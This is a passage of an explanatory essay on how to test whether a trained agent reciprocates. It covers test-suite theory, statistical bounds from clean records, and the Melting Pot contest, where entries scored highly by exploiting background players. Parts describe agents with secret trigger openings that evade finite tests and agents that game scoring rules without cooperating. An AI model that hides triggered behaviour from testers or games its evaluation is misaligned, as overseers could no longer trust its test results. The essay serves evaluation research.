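The agent with the secret opening needs L + 3 states: L to track how much of the opening the partner has played, two for ordinary tit-for-tat, and one for permanent defection. Computer scientists call machines like this combination locks. Edward Moore introduced them in 1956, in a paper of thought experiments on what an outsider can learn by feeding inputs to a sealed machine. *Testing, Optimization, and Games* (Yannakakis, 2006) explains that a tester who knows the machine is a lock with n states and d possible inputs, but doesn't know its combination, may have to try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations.

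Combination locks show that a tester needs some cap on the number of states. Given a cap, the W-method produces a finite suite that settles the question. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow each discovered it in the 1970s. Let n be the number of states in the specification (here, tit-for-tat) and m the most states that the sealed machine could have. The method, as Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it, builds each test from three parts:

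1. A sequence of inputs that leads to one of the specification's states. For tit-for-tat, the empty sequence leads to the cooperating state and a single defection by the partner leads to the defecting state.
2. Any sequence of up to m − n + 1 further inputs. The tester tries all of them, in order to drive the machine into any extra states it may have.
3. A sequence that shows which state the machine is now in. For tit-for-tat, the agent's next move is enough.

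If a machine with at most m states passes every test, it behaves like the specification on every input sequence, including the infinitely many that nobody tried. When m is two, this result agrees with the five-round match. Yannakakis points out that when every state of the specification has its own output, the tester only has to take every transition once. A partner that plays D, D, C, C takes every transition of tit-for-tat.

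Finitely many tests can settle infinitely many cases. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) explains this by noting that if there are finitely many possible outputs, there are also finitely many machines with at most m states. For each machine that differs from the specification, the tester can pick one input sequence that exposes the difference, and these sequences form a finite test suite. A twelve-state machine with two inputs and two outputs has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible designs, but the W-method needs far fewer tests because each test rules out many designs.

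The number of tests still grows very quickly with the cap. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) gives the worst-case total length of a suite as on the order of kˡn³, where k is the number of inputs and l = m − n + 1. For tit-for-tat, n and k are both 2. The formula gives only the order of growth, so the last two columns below count the matches and rounds in the W-method suite for tit-for-tat.

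| Cap on states (m) | l | kˡn³ | Matches | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 11 | 16,384 | 3,072 | 38,912 |
| 22 | 21 | 16,777,216 | 3,145,728 | 71,303,168 |

Raising the cap from 12 to 22 states multiplies the number of matches by 1,024. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, report that the W-method is optimal in the worst case and that its exponential part is unavoidable. For example, twelve states are enough for an agent that departs from tit-for-tat only after one secret nine-move opening. Any of the 512 possible openings of that length could be the secret one, so a suite that is complete for twelve states must include them all. With 22 states, the opening can be 19 moves long, and the suite needs at least 524,288 matches.

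These suites also require a fresh start for every match. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) explicitly assumes that the tester can reliably reset the system before each test. Opening a new conversation resets a language model that has no memory between conversations, but an agent that keeps learning, or keeps notes on past partners, may be impossible to reset. If such an agent played grim trigger, it would defect on every move after the tester's first defection, and the useful part of the experiment would be over. Freund, Kearns and colleagues study a related difficulty in *Efficient algorithms for learning to play repeated games against computationally bounded adversaries*: a player's past actions can strongly affect what its opponent is willing to do later.

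### Assumptions other than a cap on states

Any particular cap on a trained agent's number of states is difficult to justify. Smetsers and colleagues, discussing ordinary software, call finding a cap hard or even impossible in practice. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional true-or-false variable in a program can double the number of states. A neural network with 100 internal units that switch on and off could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states. A language model that rereads the whole history before each move could in principle treat all 1,023 decision points of a ten-round match differently, and nothing about its design suggests that twelve states would be enough to describe it.

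*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) describes such assumptions as expressing the gap between passing a finite set of tests and conforming to a specification. If the tests assume that the agent has at most twelve states, a pass therefore shows only that the agent is tit-for-tat or has more than twelve states. A tester with no independent reason to rule out the second possibility can't conclude that the agent is tit-for-tat.

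Recent work by Vaandrager and Melse replaces the cap on the number of states with an assumption that may be easier to believe. They assume that every state of the machine lies within a few inputs of one that the tester already knows how to reach. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, are complete for the much larger class of machines that satisfy this assumption. For tit-for-tat, the suite of 3,072 matches covers machines with up to 3,071 states instead of 12, as long as the partner can bring about every state within ten moves, counting either from the start or from an opening defection.

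This is a large gain for no extra testing. It also means that testers need to know whether the agent could have a way of behaving that first becomes available after a dozen rounds, rather than how complex the agent is internally. An agent that might turn on a partner after fifty rounds of mutual cooperation does have such a behavior, and the suite would miss it.

Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall inside their class. They cite experiments by Hübner and colleagues, who planted bugs in models of a train's speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a closely related method found considerably more of the bugs than conventional random testing did, even when the faulty system had more states than the cap allowed. This is a reason to choose partners systematically even if one doubts that the agent's faults fall inside the assumed class.

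A tester can also assume that only some inputs uncover hidden states. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) illustrates this with a drinks machine that never dispenses tea. If the tester assumes that pressing "tea" or "espresso" never uncovers a hidden state, a suite of 112 tests shrinks to 12. A tester of reciprocity might similarly assume that hidden states lie only behind runs of defections. The same method would then replace the 3,072 matches with 24. But none of the 24 opens with more than two cooperative moves in a row, so the suite would miss an agent that spends five rounds winning its partner's trust and then exploits it. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who cannot see inside a system cannot check whether such assumptions hold, so they combine several restricted suites and favour whichever has been finding errors.

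Kruger and colleagues (2026) assume that an error never goes away once it appears, which lets the tester stop each test at the first error. If defection is the error, the assumption holds for grim trigger but not for tit-for-tat, which goes back to cooperating.

A tester can also narrow the claim instead of adding assumptions about the agent. Larrauri and Bloem consider a component whose inputs all come from other, known components, and ask only whether it responds correctly to the sequences those components can produce. Similarly, if an agent will trade only with partners running known software, the tester needs to cover only the histories that software can generate. This may be enough for a closed system, but it does not apply to an open market, where anyone can send an agent.

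Most of this theory concerns deterministic machines, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata and to automata with numerical weights on their transitions, so the mathematics does not require determinism. Deterministic agents are still simpler to test, because the tester needs to see their move only once at each decision point. If an agent moves partly at random, the tester has to estimate probabilities from repeated observations.

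There is also some evidence that programs can pass tests in practice and still contain errors. Smetsers and colleagues used programs from a 2016 software-verification competition to compare model learning and conformance testing with a fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering a program's inputs to make new parts of its code run. On problems about finding reachable errors, the fuzzer found more errors than the other approach but missed some that the other approach found. On a different set of problems from the same competition, the fuzzer found nothing new. So one method sometimes missed errors that the other found, even in programs much smaller than a modern trained agent.

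### Are lookalike agents too contrived to matter?

A practical tester may reply that nobody trains an agent to consult a list of histories or wait for a secret opening. On this argument, training tends to produce simple rules, and tit-for-tat is about the simplest rule that fits a record of perfect reciprocation. The lookalikes are mathematically possible, but so is a curve that passes through every data point and swings wildly in between, and we usually draw a smooth line anyway.

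I think this reply is partly right.

*Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players* (1998) reported on a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one round to the next, that learned to model its partner from the moves they played. It perfectly learned tit-for-tat, a two-state machine, and tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving rule that retaliates only after successive defections and needs a third state. It could not perfectly learn a partner that switched between the two rules at random. Training can therefore recover exactly the simple rule behind a record of play. But this network was learning to describe its partner's rule, which is an easier way to arrive at tit-for-tat than training to score points.

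The appeal to simplicity also works best when the tester has already chosen partners well, because a weak set may leave several candidates tied as the simplest. An agent that plays exactly like tit-for-tat against always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat could still be playing grim trigger, which is just as simple because both strategies have two states. Tit-for-tat becomes the single simplest explanation only if the agent also matches it against a further partner, such as one that defects once and then cooperates.

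A preference for simple rules does not always favour reciprocity either. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) analyse players who pay a recurring cost for each state of their strategy. Such players may gain by switching to simpler strategies, which can undermine cooperation. If the cost is high enough, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Always-defect needs only one state. If neither the training nor the test requires an agent to respond to its partner, a preference for simplicity could just as well produce an agent that doesn't.

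The number of states may be the wrong measure of simplicity. The majority rule, which goes by the partner's whole record, takes one sentence to state, but no finite-state machine can follow it in a match of unlimited length. The machine would have to track the gap between the partner's cooperations and defections, which can grow without limit. "Copy your partner, but defect when the stakes are high" is also a short instruction for a language model, but the machines above do not take the stakes as an input. Defecting in a known final round is another simple rule. These last two rules seem likelier departures from reciprocity than a secret code, and a suite with fixed payoffs and open-ended matches would not detect either of them.

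Secret openings are also hard to rule out. An agent is very unlikely to react to any particular 20-move opening, but there are 1,048,576 of them. Suppose a tester starts with a 1 per cent suspicion that the agent reacts to one of these openings, with each equally likely. After 1,000 long matches against a random partner with no such reaction, that suspicion should fall only to 0.999 per cent. The final figure is low almost entirely because the starting figure was low, and the starting figure rests on what the tester knows about how the developers trained the agent. If someone had a motive to build in a hidden defection, 1 per cent would be too low a starting point. Reading the agent's code won't always settle the question either, because Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's code how it will behave.

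If an agent came out of ordinary training and passed tests against a well-chosen set of partners, it is reasonable to expect it to play something close to tit-for-tat in the next match of the same kind. That expectation is weaker if the match is much longer than the tested ones or has different payoffs. Passing the tests also gives little protection against a partner who is searching for a sequence of moves that makes the agent defect.

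## What does a clean record against N partners show statistically?

A tester who draws partners at random from a population can bound how often the agent fails against that population, without assuming anything about how the agent works. The bound holds even if the agent is a combination lock.

### The zero-failure bound

The population has to be something definite, such as every agent registered on a trading platform in a given month. Let p be the share of that population against which the agent would miss the pass criterion. A partner drawn at random then produces a pass with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all produce passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The tester rules out every p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, which leaves

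p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 partners the limit is 13.9 per cent, or about one partner in seven. For larger n it is close to 3/n. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this shortcut to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The last column of the table converts each limit into expected failures over 10,000 encounters with newly drawn partners.

| Clean partners | Failure rate below (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 10,000 encounters, at most |
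|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 5,270 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is 13.9 per cent or more, at most one such test in twenty comes out clean. The probability that this agent fails less often than that is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand. The two give similar bounds in this case, since a tester who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely ends up 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 13.3 per cent.

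The usual error bar doesn't show how uncertain a clean record is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula gives a margin of zero whenever a model gets everything right, so 20 passes out of 20 would be reported as 100 per cent, plus or minus zero.

A clean record against 20 partners also does little to distinguish two fairly good agents. An agent that fails against 1 per cent of partners will have a clean record 82 per cent of the time, and one that fails against 0.5 per cent will have one 90 per cent of the time. Kaur calculates that it takes 138 clean trials to shift the odds between these two agents by a factor of two, and 458 to shift them by a factor of ten.

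The tester also has to fix n in advance. An agent that fails against 5 per cent of partners has only a 4.8 per cent chance of passing 59 times in a row, but it will eventually do so if the tester restarts the count after every failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever they stop. The bound is on a slightly different quantity, the chance that the next trial shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. On records of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to get that chance below 10 per cent.

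### Why partners count and episodes don't

Real test suites have few partners and many episodes (single matches) with each. *CooT* (2025), a paper on agents that adapt to unfamiliar teammates, uses 10 evaluation partners in most of its settings and 15 in one, with 50 episodes per partner. *ROTATE* (2025) uses 64 episodes per teammate.

Episodes with the same partner are not independent draws from the population, so the formula should not count them as if they were. Suppose an agent plays 50 episodes with each of 20 partners and never fails. It would be a mistake to use n = 1,000, which gives a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for n = 20. The table shows three populations in which the agent fails in 5 per cent of encounters overall.

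| Where the failures come from | Chance of a clean record: 20 partners, 50 episodes each | Chance of a clean record: 1,000 partners, 1 episode each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of partners, in every episode | 36% | practically zero |
| 10% of partners, in half of episodes | 12% | practically zero |
| All partners, in 5% of episodes | practically zero | practically zero |

In the first population, more than a third of testers would see 1,000 clean episodes and report a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, even though the true rate is 5 per cent. Raising the number of episodes per partner from 50 to 1,000 wouldn't help them, because the partners that cause the failures aren't in the sample.

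The tester does learn more from the extra episodes about how the agent behaves with the 20 partners. Fifty clean episodes with one partner put the agent's failure rate with that partner below 5.8 per cent, and a thousand put it below 0.3 per cent. But the limit for an encounter with a twenty-first partner is still 13.9 per cent, and it holds however the agent's behaviour varies between and within partners.

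Adding partners also makes an average score more precise than adding episodes with the same partners. Suppose the agent's true cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across partners, and its rate in individual episodes with the same partner has a standard deviation of 30 points. With N partners and m episodes each, the standard error of the overall average is √(10²/N + 30²/(Nm)). For 20 partners with 50 episodes each, that is 2.4 points. Running 100 times as many episodes with the same 20 partners lowers it only to 2.2, whereas running a single episode with each of 1,000 partners lowers it to 1.0.

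An error bar therefore depends on what the researchers resample. *ROTATE* resamples training runs separately for each teammate, so its intervals describe how the method would perform if it were retrained and tested with the same teammates. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) also resamples the partners, which a claim about new partners requires. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) widens the standard error to account for correlation within groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction also fails on small samples. With a perfect record, the correction can't be made because there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the safe choice is to treat the number of partners as the sample size.

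### Certifying a standard for the next partner

A tester often wants to know whether the agent will meet some standard with a new partner over many episodes, such as failing in fewer than 1 per cent of them. The tester has seen only some of the partners and has only estimated how the agent does with each, so the answer is uncertain in two ways. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, combine these two uncertainties for an agent that faces a family of tasks, and a partner can count as a task. They assume that the agent no longer changes, that the tester draws tasks independently from the distribution that the next task will come from, and that episodes within a task are independent repeats. The tester does not need to know the distribution or the training method.

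Their method computes a cautious lower limit on the agent's performance in each task, then counts how many of these limits clear the standard. Running more episodes per task lets the tester certify a higher standard, and testing more tasks lets the certificate cover a larger share of new tasks. With their settings and an overall confidence of 99 per cent, if the limits for all 200 tasks clear the standard, the tester can certify that about 93 per cent of new tasks will too. For 20 tasks, the formula gives only about 60 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues checked certificates for simulated robots and navigation tasks against 10 million further episodes per environment, and the certificates held every time.

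*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning Under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi et al.) gives a similar result for models that serve many separate clients. The error in its bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of clients grows, and the data needed from each client grows only with the logarithm of that number.

A tester can use fewer partners by assuming that performance has a simple structure. *Certifiable Evaluation*, which uses the scores of 157 language models on 86 tasks, treats those scores as the result of r underlying factors and predicts scores on unseen tasks from a well-chosen few. It also proves that fewer than r tasks give no useful certificate. To find r for reciprocity, a tester would need a comparable table of agents' scores with different partners.

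### What breaks the bound

Most published suites fail the first assumption because researchers picked the partners by hand. Ye and colleagues' four scripted partners, for example, were not sampled from any population. If they had been drawn at random, a clean record would put the failure rate below 52.7 per cent. Because they weren't, a clean record doesn't bound the failure rate, and the use of these partners has to be justified by the situations they create.

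Partners that share a training method are a less obvious problem. Simmons and colleagues had pairs of programs land a simulated spacecraft, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They made partners by four procedures and tested every agent on partners it had never met. Agents trained by two common population-based methods scored around 280 with new partners from their own procedure, but 34.9 and 47.6 points lower with partners from the other procedures. Partners within three of the four groups were also much alike, with a standard deviation in scores of only 7 to 29 points. It was over 100 in the fourth group, whose partners had human-like reaction delays.

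This was a coordination task with no temptation to defect, so the sizes may not carry over to reciprocity. But if a tester wants to generalize to partners from any training method, the sampling unit is the method, so sixty partners from four methods are closer to four draws than to sixty.

A third problem arises when the deployment population differs from the one the tester sampled. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures involve inputs that almost never come up in testing but make up nearly all of deployment. A clean test then puts no limit on the deployment failure rate. To get a limit, the tester has to assume some link between the two populations, and the simplest is a cap on how much more common any partner can be in deployment. If no partner is more than five times as common there as in the test population, the deployment failure rate is at most five times the test rate,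 so 299 clean partners support a limit of 5 per cent instead of 1. Li and colleagues correct more precisely by weighting each trial, but besides a cap, they need to know the ratio of deployment frequency to test frequency for each kind of input, and nobody can know that for a kind of partner that does not exist yet.

Partners may also look for the agent's weaknesses. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small language model to maximize its own reward against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards then widened. When the fixed opponent was instead an agent trained to play something like tit-for-tat, the small model learned to cooperate.

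Exploiters that succeed tend to multiply. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models users who copy whichever assistants perform best, and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a standard equation from evolutionary biology in which any type that earns more than average becomes more common. Suppose 1 per cent of partners know an opening that gets the agent to keep cooperating while they defect. They earn 5 points a round from the agent, and everyone else earns 3. If each generation copies partners in proportion to their earnings, the exploiters make up half the population after nine generations. The expected number of failures in 10,000 encounters rises from 100 to 5,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. A bound that the tester correctly computed from the original population would then be badly wrong.

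### Average-case and worst-case claims

A failure rate below 1 per cent is an average, so the agent could still fail every time with one partner in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the failures. A company that runs 10,000 small trades may be content with 100 bad ones if they cost about the same as the others. But if the agent always defects after one partner cooperates, its fair treatment of the other 99 doesn't help that partner. If a hostile partner can make the agent fail and can choose how often they meet, all 10,000 encounters could be failures.

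In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) calculate how many more trials the stronger claims require. Estimating one average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² independent trials, regardless of the model's internals. Estimating the average for each of m unrelated groups takes about m times as many. Estimating only the worst group's average takes about as many as estimating them all, because any group could be the worst. At ε = 0.05, that is roughly 400 trials for one population and 40,000 for a hundred kinds of partner, ignoring constant factors.

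If the groups overlap, a tester can learn about many of them from one trial. One of Wu and colleagues' examples fits partners that cooperate at random at some fixed rate, like those of Fontana and colleagues. For matches of k rounds, a tester can simultaneously estimate the agent's average result at every possible rate, using a number of matches that grows only a little faster than the square root of k.

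As the lookalike agents showed, this kind of testing cannot support a claim that the agent never fails. It also cannot give even a rough count of the partner move sequences that make the agent fail. A 30-round match has 537 million possible sequences, and by Wu and colleagues' argument, 67,000 matches would not be enough to reliably estimate the number of failing sequences to within 1,000. However, 1,000 failing sequences would hardly affect an average.

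Worst-case guarantees are possible for partners that closely resemble the tested ones. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that if every real partner's move probabilities lie within a distance ε of some tested partner's, the agent's score over T rounds differs by less than εT²R/2, where R is the largest payoff. They tried this on a three-round prisoner's dilemma with nine scripted partners and 512 new ones within ε = 0.5. With a top payoff of 5, the bound is 11.25 points out of a maximum score of 15, which is almost no guarantee. Limiting the difference to one point over ten rounds would require ε below 0.004.

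Their results also show that an agent can get a good worst-case score without reciprocating. The agent they trained for the best worst case scored at least 3 points against every partner, old or new, by mostly defecting. The agent they trained for the best average played something close to grim trigger. It averaged 8.54 against the original nine partners, compared with 7.69 for the mostly defecting agent, but its worst score was only 2. A worst-case test of reciprocity would therefore need a response criterion, for the same reason an average-case test does.

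Testers look for the worst case by training a partner to exploit the agent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) audits cooperative agents with free-riders trained to do as well as possible against them. A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret because a different search might have succeeded. Kaur would count the whole search as a single trial, however many matches it took, because each attempt builds on the last. For a single clean trial, the zero-failure upper bound on the failure rate is 95 per cent.

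## How do agents come to fit the test partners instead of learning to reciprocate?

The bound for a clean record assumes that developers finish the agent before anyone draws the test partners. In practice, developers often know some of the partners or see early scores, and they change the agent in response. An agent can come to fit the test in three ways:

- Developers train it on the test partners.
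- Developers keep the partners out of training but use test scores to choose between designs.
- The scoring rule gives high marks for uncooperative play, so the agent can score well without anyone having seen the partners or the scores.

### An agent fitted to one partner

Suppose a test suite contains a two-strikes partner, which cooperates until the agent has defected twice and then defects for the rest of the match. Over ten rounds with the usual payoffs, tit-for-tat earns 30 points against it. An agent trained on this partner can earn the maximum of 34 by defecting in round one, cooperating for eight rounds and defecting again in round ten, when the partner has no time left to retaliate. This lowers the partner's score from 30 to 24.

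The trained agent only has to learn a fixed sequence of ten moves, so it can ignore what its partner does. Against grim trigger, the same sequence earns 6 points, while tit-for-tat again earns 30. A tester who tested only with the two-strikes partner and judged agents by score would prefer the agent that doesn't reciprocate.

Training on material that resembles the test has a similar effect on language models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model improved little on other tasks.

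### How Melting Pot separates training from testing

Melting Pot was designed to measure how agents treat players they have never met. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250.

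Each game world, with its map, objects and rules, is called a substrate. Developers can train their agents, the focal population, in it as much as they like, usually by having them play one another. The tester then adds a background population of programs that the focal agents have never played with. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background players, and the scenario tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few strangers arrive. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal agents may have to adapt to local conventions. The 2021 version also had a mode that filled every place with copies of one focal agent, to show what would happen if everyone behaved like it. In every mode, the main score is the average points per focal player, and background players' points do not count.

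The background players, or bots, are part trained and part scripted. Designers decide how a bot should behave and train it with rewards for particular events, such as cleaning a polluted river. For more complicated behaviour, they train one network to pursue several goals and write a short script that switches between them. One bot made this way cleans the river only when other players are cleaning it. Designers then watch candidate bots play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject those that don't behave as intended, so testers know roughly what rule each bot follows.

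Agapiou and colleagues let researchers train agents however they like, except on the test scenarios. To find out how high a score can go, they break this rule themselves and train agents called exploiters directly on a single scenario for a billion steps. But in one scenario of Clean Up, a game about sharing the work of cleaning a river, the exploiter did no better than an agent that moved at random. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to exploiters being selfish in games that require cooperation.

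Separating the populations did reveal weaknesses that had not shown up in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's points. In two of the games, these agents did about as well with one another as selfish agents did, but scored much worse in the test scenarios. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

### The 2023 contest

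Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report on a competition that attracted more than 600 participants. Teams had to submit agents for four substrates:

- In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, eight players collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When two players interact, the resources they carry determine their payoffs.
- In Clean Up, seven players eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.
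- In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster if most are the same colour, but players differ in which colour they prefer.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn points by claiming walls, and can destroy walls or remove one another from the game.

The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
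| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | all 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, teams had the code for the background players and could submit two entries a day. The practice phase lasted ten days. Teams couldn't see the held-out bots, but they received scores against some of them and could adjust their agents in response. For the final, each team chose up to three of its existing entries, and only the best one counted.

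The teams had already received feedback on 12 of the 51 final scenarios, and the other 39 were new to everyone. If a team had raised its average by 0.20 on the 12 familiar scenarios and gained nothing on the rest, its final score would have risen by about 0.05. Eight teams beat the best baseline in both the practice phase and the final, so scores did not generally collapse when the new scenarios were added. But Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended, so even the 39 new ones may have been an easy test of generalisation.

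### High scores without cooperation

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training agents, and refined the rules by watching how they performed. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same routine as a background player, and tried to manoeuvre it into range of a beam that could remove it from the game.

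The contest's scoring made this a sensible approach. With the usual payoffs, a focal agent earns 2 points more by defecting against a background player that always cooperates than by cooperating with it, and the background player's loss doesn't affect the score. When two focal agents meet, both sets of points count. They average 3 points if both cooperate, 2.5 if one defects and 1 if both do. The best policy is therefore to cooperate with other focal agents and defect against any background player that won't retaliate. Unlike reciprocity, which responds to what the other player has done, this policy bases cooperation on who the other player is.

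Two other leading teams reached the same conclusion. MeltingTeam called it the ideal strategy for the prisoner's dilemma, and the team named rookie wanted its agents to cooperate only weakly with background players or defect against them. Neither team found a reliable way to tell the two groups apart in that game, so both used simpler strategies. The table shows how five of the top six teams approached the game.

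| Team | Approach to the prisoner's dilemma | Reason to answer defection with defection |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Prefers the resource for defection, then interacts with the nearest player | None |
| rookie | Gives each agent a fixed strategy, either cooperation or defection | None |
| Tess-v1 | Trains with a large bonus for cooperative interactions | None |
| monkey_king | Cooperates until it has suffered five defections, then defects | Yes |
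| MeltingTeam | Trains with points only for mutual cooperation | None |

Only monkey_king describes a policy that depends on how other players have behaved, and it is a patient version of grim trigger. The public scenarios had included bots that retaliated after one, two or three defections, so teams knew that reciprocity was part of the test. Most of them evidently found that they didn't need reciprocity to score well. MeltingTeam tried training with the public bots but stopped because it slowed training and didn't help much.

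Some focal agents also took advantage of bots that reciprocated. In one Clean Up scenario, background players started cleaning the river if a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned until the background players started, and then left to eat apples. In a Territory scenario, two focal agents killed the only background player and shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal scores often left background players with low ones, especially if the agents followed hand-written rules.

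The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, but they scored only whether the focal agents achieved their goals.

Trivedi and colleagues nevertheless call the contest a success. It drew varied entries, several entries beat established baselines, and analysing the entries showed how to improve the evaluation. They also checked the ranking with an average that drops the best and worst quarters of episodes, and the order stayed the same. This is evidence that the ranking would hold in a rerun of the same 51 scenarios, but it doesn't show that it would hold with other partners.

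The organisers admit to agents "overfitting too much despite the zero-shot generalization structure". They had expected agents trained by reinforcement learning not to exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they hadn't allowed for hand-written rules that did. The top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others, so the organisers would now rank entries on each substrate separately. They also recommend more varied scenarios and several measures of social welfare. The planned successor contest, based on the Concordia platform, was to use language-model agents.

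### Did lower-scoring entries reciprocate more?

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the contest to estimate what the entries could do besides score points. The organisers had given each of the 51 scenarios 16 yes-or-no labels for the demands it made on agents, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and convention following. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and fitted a statistical model to each entry's scores.

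The model gives each entry one ability, θ, for each of the seven demands, and a base chance, ρ, that stands in when a demand is absent. The expected score in a scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the product of seven factors:

expected score = f₁ × f₂ × … × f₇,

where fⱼ is θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j, and ρ if it doesn't. Because the factors multiply, a high ability in one area does not make up for a low ability in another.

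The winning team's three entries had estimated reciprocity of 0.41 to 0.42, while two entries from Team 4, which placed lower, had estimates of 0.82 and 0.83. The model's uncertainty ranges for the two teams are far apart. The table shows the model's predictions for one entry from each team.

| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
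| Winning team | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The winner's expected score halves when a scenario requires reciprocity, but Team 4's hardly changes. Tešić and colleagues found that higher-scoring entries generally had higher base chances, and they think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

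Part of that result comes from how Tešić and colleagues chose the demands. Three of the 16 labels duplicated others, which left 13. Tešić and colleagues kept the seven that went with lower scores among the top entries and dropped the other six, reasoning that a real demand ought to make a scenario harder. But this selection would produce a similar pattern even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. Some labels would go with lower scores by chance, and in a model that used only those labels, top entries would do better when the "demands" were absent. The base chance is also partly another measure of overall performance, because it enters the product once for every absent demand.

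The comparison between Team 4 and the winner is less vulnerable to this problem, because both teams faced the same scenarios with the same labels. But the model infers reciprocity from the points the focal agents earn, so an entry gets a high estimate if it scores well in scenarios labelled as demanding reciprocity, however it earned those points. Getting reciprocating bots to clean the river and then no longer helping, as some agents did, would raise an entry's reciprocity estimate. To find out whether Team 4's agents reciprocated, someone would have to check how their moves changed with their partners' conduct.

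The difference could also come from the substrates. The organisers had found that the winner's best entry was weak in the prisoner's dilemma generally. If many of the scenarios labelled for reciprocity came from that game, the low estimate might reflect bad play in one game. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the substrates, that some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and that the labels overlapped. They also left several entries out of the ability profiles because the model predicted those entries' scores poorly.

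The reanalysis supports the limited conclusion that the ranking by total points did not match the ranking in scenarios meant to require reciprocity. The winner's published rules are more direct evidence that it wasn't reciprocating, because under them, whether it defects in the prisoner's dilemma depends on which resources are in view.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A team can also fit a test by submitting many versions of an agent and keeping the one that scores best, even without exploiting the scoring rule or training on the partners. Some versions will do well by chance against the partners in the suite, and choosing the highest score favours those versions.

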